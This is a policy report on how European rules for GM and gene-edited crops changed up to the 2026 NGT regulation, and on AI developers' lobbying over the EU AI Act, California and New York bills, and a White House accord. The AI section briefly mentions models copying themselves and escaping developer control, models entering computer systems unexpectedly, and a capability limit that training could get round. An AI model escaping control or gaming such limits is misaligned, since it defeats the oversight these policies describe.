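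The companies probably also affected the timing of the dispute. The soybeans arrived unlabelled in the same year as the British announcement about mad cow disease, and shoppers could not tell which foods contained them. That gave retailers and newspapers an immediate grievance that did not depend on proving any danger. If Monsanto had waited, or had begun with a labelled product as Zeneca did, the dispute might have started later and among fewer people. It would probably have been less bitter in Britain. Opinion there had been closer to America's than opinion in Sweden or Germany was, and British retailers told Monsanto's own researchers how angry they were. There is much less reason to think better conduct would have calmed opposition in Austria or Denmark.

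It is harder to say whether supermarkets would have kept GM ingredients. Labels and separate supplies would have answered the complaint that shoppers had no choice, and British shoppers had bought labelled GM tomato paste in large numbers. But labels would also have made GM soya easier to avoid, and a single chain advertising itself as GM-free could still have pushed the rest to follow. At best, more careful companies might have kept some labelled GM foods on British shelves for a few more years.

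Even if the companies had behaved better, European farmers would probably have planted very little GM seed. Several governments were hostile before Monsanto had done anything to provoke them, the EU's voting rules let a few governments block the rest, and most farmers could manage without the seed. The companies' conduct did make the conflict sharper and gave opponents a villain.

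## What did the industry do differently with gene-edited crops, and has Europe relented?

In June 2026 the EU adopted a law that will let companies sell many gene-edited plants under nearly the same rules as ordinary ones. The EU kept its rules for GM crops such as Monsanto's soybean. The gene-editing companies had offered more appealing products this time and found more allies, though critics think they also repeated some of Monsanto's mistakes.

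### Editing a plant's own DNA

The older methods of genetic engineering insert a new gene at a more or less random place in a plant's DNA. Gene editing lets scientists choose where to make the change. The best-known tool is CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012. It uses a protein to find and cut a particular stretch of DNA. If the scientists do nothing more, the cell repairs the cut and leaves a small mutation, which may switch a gene on or off. If they also give the cell a DNA template to copy, they can specify the change or add a whole gene, even one from another species. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) reports that Doudna compares CRISPR to a "surgical scalpel", while people have likened the older methods to a blacksmith's hammer.

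Scientists still use those older methods to get the cutting protein into the plant, so a newly edited plant usually contains foreign DNA. They can then cross it with unedited plants and keep only the offspring that have the edit but not the foreign DNA. If the edit is a small mutation, the DNA of those offspring looks just like that of a plant that mutated naturally or after a breeder exposed it to radiation.

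### The 2018 judgment

European law had exempted plants bred by mutagenesis since 1990, but it was unclear whether gene editing counted as mutagenesis. Confédération paysanne, a French union of small farmers, and eight other associations argued in a French court that the newer techniques carried the same risks as inserting foreign genes. The court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

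On 25 July 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with the farmers. Its press release, *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018), explains that the exemption covered only techniques with a long safety record. The court thought the risks of the newer techniques "might prove to be similar" to those of inserting a foreign gene, because breeders could use them to get the same effects and produce new varieties far faster. Under the precautionary principle, that possibility was enough to exclude them from the exemption.

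The court was interpreting a law from 2001 and did not find that edited plants were dangerous. But under its ruling, a breeder who made a mutation with radiation could sell the seed as an ordinary variety, while one who made the same mutation with CRISPR needed a full GM authorisation. The ruling was also hard to enforce, because no laboratory test can tell the two plants apart. In 2021 the European Commission concluded that the GM rules were unsuitable for gene-edited plants, and in 2023 it proposed a new law.

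### Better products and more friends

The first GM crops had offered shoppers almost nothing, but developers of edited crops talked about mushrooms that don't brown and a soybean with healthier oil. EUbusiness, a news site, lists low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize among the products on sale or in advanced development outside the EU. Developers were also editing soybeans and maize to tolerate herbicides, as they had with the first GM crops.

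They also had more support from the rest of the food industry. In the late 1990s, European food manufacturers removed GM ingredients to protect their brands. In 2026 their trade association, FoodDrinkEurope, joined the farmers' organisation Copa-Cogeca, the seed trade and the biotechnology companies in welcoming the new law. Their joint statement, with 30 signatories, described edited crops as a way to cope with climate change, pests and disease and to use resources more efficiently, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update*. Monsanto had also promised less pesticide and more food, but this time farmers and food companies made such promises too.

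European shoppers have had hardly any chance to buy gene-edited foods, so it is too early to say whether they are convinced. Strong early sales may not settle the question either, since Zeneca's genetically modified tomato paste sold well at first but later disappeared from the shelves.

### Kuzma's criticism

Jennifer Kuzma, who studies attitudes to biotechnology, warned in 2018 that developers risked provoking another revolt. In *Regulating Gene-Edited Crops*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she accused them of four failings.

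She thought they lacked integrity because they invented reassuring names, such as "precision breeding", that hid the use of genetic engineering. She also thought they lacked transparency because they supported a draft American labelling rule that would exempt many edited foods, although more than 90 percent of consumers wanted GM food labelled.

Her third complaint was about oversight. Companies had been writing to USDA to ask whether particular edited plants fell under its rules, and the department had replied that many did not, without any public discussion. Its test was whether a plant contained plant-pest DNA, and many edited plants had none. Kuzma thought this test a poor guide to risk. Her example was a golf-course grass that Scotts Miracle-Gro had engineered to survive Roundup. It escaped from field trials in Oregon and clogged irrigation ditches, and the company spent millions of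 dollars removing it. USDA still cleared the grass for sale in 2017, saying it had no power to consider whether a GM plant might become a weed. That January it had proposed a rule to give itself this power, but it withdrew the proposal in November after developers objected.

Finally, Kuzma accused developers of hiding their interests behind science. After arguing for decades that regulators should look only at the finished plant, not at how it was made, they were now arguing that edited plants needed less regulation because the process was more precise.

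Developers generally answer that many edited plants are no different from ordinary ones. Zachary Lippman, a plant biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory whom Kuzma quotes, said that editing leaves "what would be equivalent to a natural mutation". He is right about small mutations in plants with no foreign DNA left, and his argument is consistent with judging only the finished plant. But it doesn't apply to plants into which scientists have edited a whole new gene. It also doesn't address Kuzma's point about labels, because people may want to know how a company made their food even if it is safe.

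The revolt she predicted has not happened so far. But many of the crops she described had not reached the market when she wrote, and consumers who do not know they are eating such crops can hardly revolt against them.

### What the EU adopted

EU law calls gene editing and related methods "new genomic techniques", or NGTs. The new law, the European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), or Regulation 2026/1388, covers plants whose DNA breeders have changed at a chosen place and plants that have received DNA from a plant they could have been crossed with. Any plant with a gene from an organism it could not have been crossed with stays under the older GM rules.

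| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those with changes that could have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding | All other plants that the regulation covers |
| Before sale | Officials verify the category but do not assess risk | Risk assessment and authorisation |
| Labels | On seed only | On seed and food, as for GM crops |
| Can a country ban cultivation? | Not under the GM opt-out | Yes |
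| Organic farming | Prohibited | Prohibited |

In a category 1 plant, breeders may delete any amount of DNA but insert or replace no more than 20 of its chemical "letters" at a time, with at most three such changes in each sequence that codes for a protein. They may add longer stretches from plants that could be crossed with the crop, usually only if these do not interrupt one of the crop's own genes. The total limit is 20 changes for each set of chromosomes, so a potato, which has four sets, could have 80 changes, and bread wheat, which has six, could have 120.

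These limits are based on how much a plant differs from what ordinary breeding could produce. They are only a rough guide to risk, because one small change can matter more than 20 others.

A breeder who wants to run a field trial must first send DNA data and other evidence to a national authority, which has 30 working days to check it. The Commission and other countries then have 20 days to object. The national authority decides unless someone objects, in which case the Commission decides after consulting the EU's food safety authority. A company that has not run trials in the EU applies to the food safety authority instead, and the Commission decides.

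Member states have only an advisory vote on the Commission's decision, so a few governments cannot block a category 1 plant the way five of them blocked GM crops in 1999.

Bags of category 1 seed must carry the label "NGT-1" and an identification number, and a public database will list every approved plant. Food companies can therefore trace which seed a farmer used and arrange a separate supply, which they couldn't do with Monsanto's soybeans in 1996. Food made from these plants needs no special label. Shoppers can avoid edited food by buying organic, although the regulation tolerates accidental traces in organic products.

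Patents were the most contentious part. In 2024 the European Parliament voted to ban them on edited plants, but negotiators later dropped the ban. Applicants must instead disclose any patents they know of, and those who own one must say whether they will license it on fair terms, though nobody checks these statements. The Commission must oversee a voluntary code of conduct on licensing and study the effects of patents a year after the first products go on sale.

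The regulation took effect on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the GM rules, as the European Commission confirms.

### Two traits that cannot qualify

Plants edited to tolerate a herbicide or to make a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, however small the change. EUbusiness reports that Parliament asked for this exclusion. Nearly all land under GM crops grows varieties with at least one of these two traits.

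The regulation's preamble gives reasons for both. Farmers who grow herbicide-tolerant crops carelessly can end up with resistant weeds or use more herbicide, and the EU wants to reduce pesticide use. Plants that make an insecticide may also harm pollinators. Experience with glyphosate supports the concern about herbicide-tolerant crops, but the National Academies' findings on insects on farms growing Bt crops weaken the concern about pollinators.

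The preamble also states that herbicide-tolerant plants can cause these problems "regardless of the breeding technique". Yet herbicide-tolerant crops made with older forms of mutagenesis do not need a GM authorisation. If weeds were the only concern, the EU would have reason to regulate those crops the same way. Its decision to single out edited plants suggests that the reputation of the first GM crops mattered too. Supporters were promising crops that needed less pesticide, and fast-tracking another crop like the Roundup Ready soybean would have made that promise hard to believe.

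### What opponents object to

The main objection is that nobody will assess the risks of a category 1 plant before it goes on sale. Austria argues that this breaches the precautionary principle and the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*. Austria accepts that the techniques may be useful. Hungary wanted a risk assessment and a label for every edited plant, and wanted each country to be free to refuse the plants, according to a statement published by the Council of the European Union (2026).

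Some opponents exaggerate. EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), a statement from Friends of the Earth Europe, says edited plants will escape "all types of safety checks" and nobody will be accountable for harm. But category 2 plants still need a risk assessment, and ordinary food law and environmental liability apply to category 1. A food whose nutritional value has changed significantly needs a separate safety assessment for novel foods. Meunier (2026), in *The deregulation of the GMO/NGT adopted in Strasbourg*, writes that companies will get the lighter status simply by declaring it, but the regulation requires evidence and an official check. He is right that companies will not have to provide a way to detect these plants, so it will be difficult to trace any harm to the plants.

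The objection about patents has broader support. Arche Noah, an Austrian group that conserves old crop varieties, has counted roughly 2,000 patent applications worldwide for edited plants. Small breeders fear they will need licences from companies such as Bayer and Corteva to use traits that could also arise naturally. Their concern is reasonable, given the licences Hawaii's papaya growers had to negotiate. The new law gives breeders more information about patents but no right to a licence.

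GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that the Slovak government and a group led by the German organic breeder Dottenfelder Bio-Saat have each challenged the regulation in court.

Campaigners have already brought a similar case against ministers in England, which adopted a law on "precision breeding" in 2023 and detailed rules in 2025 that treat edited plants much as category 1 does. Bosse (2026), in *EU Parliament rejects last-minute patent amendments and passes NGT Regulation*, explains that the minister decided against compulsory labels after officials wrongly told him he could require them only on seed. A High Court judge rejected three of the campaigners' arguments but let them pursue the claim that the minister's decision was irrational. The court was due to consider a remedy in November 2026, according to Case (2026), in *Gene-editing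 regulations face High Court remedy hearing*.

### The American exemption

In 2020 the USDA formally exempted genetically engineered plants if breeders could have made the same changes conventionally. It also introduced a quicker review for other GM plants. More than 200 crops went through the new process in four years, according to the American Society of Plant Biologists' *Policy Update*.

On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the whole rule because of flaws in how USDA had made it. SIVB (2025) reports that the government did not appeal and USDA went back to its earlier rules. Decisions USDA made before the ruling remain valid.

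The ruling affected edited crops less than conventional GM crops. Most crops made with CRISPR also fall outside USDA's control under the earlier rules, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Some Biotechnology Product Reviews Have Gotten Faster, Despite Changing Regulations*. Developers of conventional GM crops, however, must again petition the department with expensive field data. The gap that Kuzma criticised in 2018 has therefore reopened.

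USDA intends to change the rules again. It planned to issue an interim rule in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In May it asked the public for ideas on future regulation (Beveridge & Diamond, *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation*).

### What the closure cost

It is easier to identify who lost from Europe's closure to GM crops than to estimate the total cost, which depends on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. If the EU had approved more GM crops, supermarkets might still have refused to sell them, and farmers would then have had little reason to plant them for food.

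American maize growers lost most of their European market in the late 1990s. European livestock farmers lost less, because they could still import GM soybeans. European maize growers who had trouble with the corn borer lost access to Bt seed, except in Spain and Portugal. Most other European farmers probably lost little directly, since they grew few soybeans and could manage with ordinary seed.

European plant science may have suffered most, though no one can estimate the value of the varieties that were never bred. Field trials of GM crops in the EU had already collapsed by 2003, and the 2018 judgment put gene-edited crops under the same rules for another ten years.

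People disagree about how good those varieties would have been. John Murphy of the Irish Farmers' Association says that edited crops would help farmers who face rising costs and have fewer pesticides to use, and that other countries have had the technology for years. Jan Plagge, president of the organic farming body IFOAM Organics Europe, calls the alleged benefits "pure speculation". Friends of the Earth says edited crops have mostly disappointed outside Europe. If so, Europe has missed little by waiting, though closing a large market may have discouraged companies from developing better crops. Waiting also benefited organic growers and shoppers who valued food without GM ingredients.

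### Why Europe changed its mind

National governments narrowly approved the regulation on 21 April 2026. Eighteen of the 27 countries, representing 66.59 percent of the EU's population, voted in favour, according to Inf'OGM. The threshold was 65 percent, so the vote would have failed if a supporting country the size of Sweden had abstained. Six countries voted against, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. All five countries whose governments vowed in 1999 to block GM approvals (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) voted in favour.

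They had not accepted GM crops in general, and neither had the European Parliament. It approved the regulation on 17 June, when opponents failed to win the absolute majority they needed to amend it. But the next month it voted by 460 to 189 to object to renewing the authorisation of a GM maize, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 115(2) and (3)* (2026). Of the 72 voting members of Patriots for Europe, a right-wing group, 59 supported the objection. In June the group's speaker, Silvia Sardone, had backed the regulation and said that the group "remain opposed" to GM crops but considered edited ones "entirely different".

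That is strong evidence that the new technology made the difference. Politicians could support edited plants without going back on their opposition to GM crops, because the plants contained no genes from unrelated species. Officials also had a practical reason to change the law, because there was no test for many of the edited plants.

Supporters also cited competition. The regulation's preamble mentions Europe's competitiveness and "strategic autonomy", and English ministers hoped to gain an advantage by moving first. But Europe also faced American competition in 1999 and closed its market anyway, so competition alone probably doesn't explain the change in policy.

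GMWatch's *Review 606* links the industry's recent success to Brexit and the rise of the far right. The 2024 elections help to explain why the law is so favourable to industry, but not why Europe was willing to reopen the question. The previous Parliament had already voted for a version of the law in April 2024, before the elections, but it wanted labels on food and a ban on patents. The new Parliament accepted a law with neither.

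Better conduct by the companies probably mattered least. They won over farmers and food manufacturers, which must have made it easier for governments to vote in favour. But they still opposed the food labels that would have given shoppers a choice or, like Monsanto in 1996, were content to do without them.

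## What have AI developers asked of lawmakers, and what have they fought?

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee to have the government license companies like his. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous". Most leading developers have accepted duties to publish their safety plans but resisted rules that could stop a release or make them liable for harm, though Anthropic has accepted more than the others.

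### A request for licences

Altman told the senators in 2023 that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical". He proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw the licence of any developer that broke its safety standards. Developers would have to test, for example, whether a model could copy itself and escape their control, and outside experts would carry out audits. He wanted lighter treatment for small companies and open-source projects.

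At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM said Congress should regulate risky uses of AI, not the technology itself, and saw no need for a new agency.

Congress did not create one. That July, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including a promise to let outside experts test their models before release.

### Europe writes its rules

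The EU was already far along with its AI Act, which sorts AI systems mainly by how people use them. A company that sells a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must manage the system's risks, document how it works and let people oversee it. ChatGPT did not fit this scheme, because the same model can write poems or screen applicants. The European Parliament therefore wanted separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models.

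OpenAI had been lobbying on this point since 2022. In a paper that Time magazine obtained in June 2023, the company told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not "a high-risk system" by itself, though customers could put it to high-risk uses. Parliament's draft that month gave general-purpose models lighter duties than high-risk systems, as OpenAI preferred. This is consistent with Altman's Senate testimony, since he wanted licences for models much more capable than GPT-3. But eight days after testifying, he told reporters in London that OpenAI would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

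That autumn, European developers led the resistance. After lobbying by Mistral, a French developer, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, the governments of France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on general-purpose models. They mostly failed. The agreement of December 2023 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it and have a policy for respecting copyright. If training the model took more than ten trillion trillion calculations, the developer must also test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

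In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice on how to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, though Google warned that the Act could slow AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The same month, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, had already asked for one. They argued that companies could not prepare for duties when the technical standards explaining them did not exist. The complaint was fair, because the standards bodies had missed their deadlines. The Commission at first ruled out any pause, but in November 2025 it proposed one. In May 2026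 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone most high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery to August 2028.

The postponement does not cover makers of general-purpose models, whose duties have applied since August 2025. Frontier developers therefore gained less from it than companies that sell hiring software or medical devices.

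### The bill that California's governor vetoed

The hardest fight over a state AI bill in the United States came in 2024, over California State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a catastrophe, such as mass casualties.

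Anthropic said in July that it would support the bill only if Wiener changed it. The company opposed a new state agency for frontier models and wanted the state to punish developers for catastrophes rather than for inadequate precautions. In August legislators dropped the agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this.

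OpenAI opposed even the amended bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it would "slow the pace of innovation", and asked for federal policy instead of "a patchwork of state laws". Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their cost and size, so it would exempt small but dangerous models and impose strict rules on large ones even if people used them only for harmless tasks.

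### Two laws about disclosure

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. Large developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Before the final vote, Wiener removed a requirement for outside audits.

Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The company preferred a federal law but wrote that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI got a small part of what it asked for, because California can accept an equivalent federal rule in place of its own incident reports. After Newsom signed the law, Meta called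 it a positive step.

OpenAI's treatment of one of the bill's supporters drew criticism even from its own staff. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the small advocacy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding his private messages about SB 53. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had sided with Musk in his lawsuit against the company. The lawsuit might justify questions about money, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

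New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, a stronger bill by Assembly Member Alex Bores. Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve* refers to an "industry campaign to kill it" and includes an article in which Bores argues that the act would counter the incentive to release dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, only after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite much of it to resemble SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the revised act and repeated that they wanted a federal law.

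| Bill | Could it forbid a release? | Time allowed to report a serious incident | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Yes, if the risk of catastrophe was unreasonable | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for later violations |
| SB 53, signed in 2025 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | $1 million |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Yes, if the risk of catastrophe was unreasonable | 72 hours | $10 million, $30 million for later violations |
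| RAISE Act, as amended | No | 72 hours | $1 million, $3 million for later violations |

Under the laws that survived, a state can punish a developer for breaking its published safety plan, but the developer decides most of what the plan contains. A $1 million penalty is also trivial for these companies. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing (November 2026).

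In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed over an Illinois bill. The bill would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported it, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

### Overriding the states

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that developers voluntarily cooperate with federal testing in return for relief from state rules. Google also asked for national rules that would override state ones.

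In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without creating federal rules to replace them. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal money for broadband. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times as "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a national transparency law. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

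Supporters tried again that autumn but failed to get a similar measure into the annual defence bill. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so it directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* points out that the order went against voters in states as different as California and South Dakota. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht compares the order to a cheque written by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, that supporters of faster AI development had to cash in 2026.

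Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules by the midterm elections. State lawmakers had introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, and the policy framework that the White House published in March 2026 focused on overriding state rules. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* explains why Congress struggled to reach a deal. Everyone agreed that states should keep some powers, such as protecting children, but Democrats wanted more exceptions, and each one was likely to lose Republican votes.

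Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced a joint bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Democrats' victory in November made a tougher law more likely. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass one in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models and overrides fewer state laws. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that her party cannot wait for the 2028 election. Trump would still have to sign the bill, and Hashim speculates that losing might make the president more willing.

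### What the companies spent on lobbying

American companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million, nearly double its previous figure, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, nearly triple its previous figure, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Google spent about $6.5 million, much the same as in earlier years. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

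The newer companies are catching up quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together disclosed about $7.5 million in lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

These totals show how much a company cares about Washington but not what it wants there, and Google and Meta also lobby on many subjects besides AI. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in the first half of the year while supporting several of the rules that OpenAI opposed. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, therefore overstated the case when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". His claim is even less accurate for election spending.

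### The midterms

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its money came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First, which started a few months later, favors stronger safeguards.

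Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the gift on elections, though Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. The restriction limits election spending less than it seems to, because the nonprofit can use the gift for its other work and spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns.

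Both networks spent more on Bores's Democratic primary for Congress in New York City than on any other race. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had therefore defeated a lawmaker who wrote a law it disliked, without winning the seat for an opponent of such laws.

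Leading the Future then became cautious and put most of its general election money into safe seats. White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that a super PAC can make its record look good this way, since it counts candidates who were going to win anyway. Sledge calculates that by late October only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

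Leading the Future did badly in the races that were in doubt. Gage counts three and says it lost them all, while Hashim counts only one, the South Carolina Senate race. In that race, its affiliates backed Darline Graham, a Republican, with $4.8 million, according to press reports. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

Four of the Democrats Public First backed in the general election won, including Wiener, who will now sit in the House of Representatives, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Leading the Future's losing candidates were also Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, so party explains these results at least as well as AI policy does. Hashim makes the more modest and sounder point that members of Congress, who feared Leading the Future because they thought it could end their careers, now have less reason to fear it.

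By Gage's figures, super PACs that favour stronger rules or campaign against the AI industry's influence spent $44.4 million by 6 November, while those on Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million. Stan gives a higher total of $79 million, from a different tracker. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, their leaders and their investors, but that figure combines both sides, and much of the money had not gone into campaigns. The centre argues that a few very rich donors drown out everyone else's views on how to regulate AI. This objection applies to both sides, so a voter who agrees with Anthropic could still accept it.

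By then, OpenAI's leaders were backing away from political spending. According to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026), the Brockmans had promised Leading the Future $50 million. They had given half when Brockman told staff he had no plans to give the rest, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages and attributes his decision to pressure from employees. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), but it finished with more than $20 million and says it will return in 2028.

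### Promises to the White House

While Congress argued, the Trump administration reached its own agreement with AI companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it announced alongside an executive order on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The Accord is not binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

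A government task force oversees it. Hashim and Irwin write that at its first meeting in October, the task force commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and keeping control of models. It also asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to set up a way to report incidents. The task force has to reconcile what Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

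On 3 December the task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and set dates. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the details:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models |
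| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce controls to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board review compliance with the Accord |

The companies have promised the government that they will be audited, a requirement California had removed from SB 53 a year earlier. This is a real concession if they keep their promise. But each company will hire its own auditor, and it can leave a voluntary agreement more easily than it can ignore a law.

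### Assessors inside the labs

An outside assessor is useful only if it can see enough to find problems and can publish what it finds. Some companies have gone further on both counts than the Accord's published deadlines require. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, nearly the same access as its own staff. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

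OpenAI made a similar arrangement in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), they work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Neither arrangement lets the assessors stop a release, but an unfavourable report could give regulators or customers a reason to act.

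### An agreed limit

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman went further and proposed that the leading developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would rise in steps over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each step. They said they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

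Such an agreement needs a measure of capability that every company accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is low when a model gives a high probability to each word that actually comes next, and more capable models generally score lower.

Anthropic replied four days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), in which co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he thought the measure was poor because it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting rewards for success. Such training could make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting text,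 so the model would stay under the limit.

Kaplan objected to the measure used to set limits, but he did not reject limits as such. The proposal is closer to what Altman told the Senate in 2023 than to what he said in 2025, because it would require developers to show that a model was safe before going further. The important difference is who would decide. In 2023 Altman wanted a government agency that could revoke licences, whereas this plan starts with an agreement among companies.

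### The companies' reasons and their critics

Developers have consistently given three reasons for resisting state and European rules. They say that conflicting state laws would be costly to follow, that heavy regulation would let China overtake the United States, and that governments are setting standards before anyone knows how to measure the risks.

Conflicting laws are a real problem for a company that sells the same model everywhere, though so far a small one for frontier safety, because New York rewrote its act to resemble California's. As with state food labels, this is a reason to pass a single national law, but not a weak one. The argument about China has some force against rules that would delay a release, but very little against SB 53, since publishing a safety plan hardly slows anyone down. The complaint about early standards was well founded in Europe, but a government can address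 it by moving a deadline, so it does not justify dropping the duty.

Groups such as the AI Now Institute, in a chapter called *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, object that the industry presents binding rules as a threat to progress in order to weaken them. The state bills support this view. Each attempt to let a state block a dangerous release failed or was removed from the text, and companies or their investors had lobbied against it. But they were not solely responsible, since both governors had their own doubts and could have refused.

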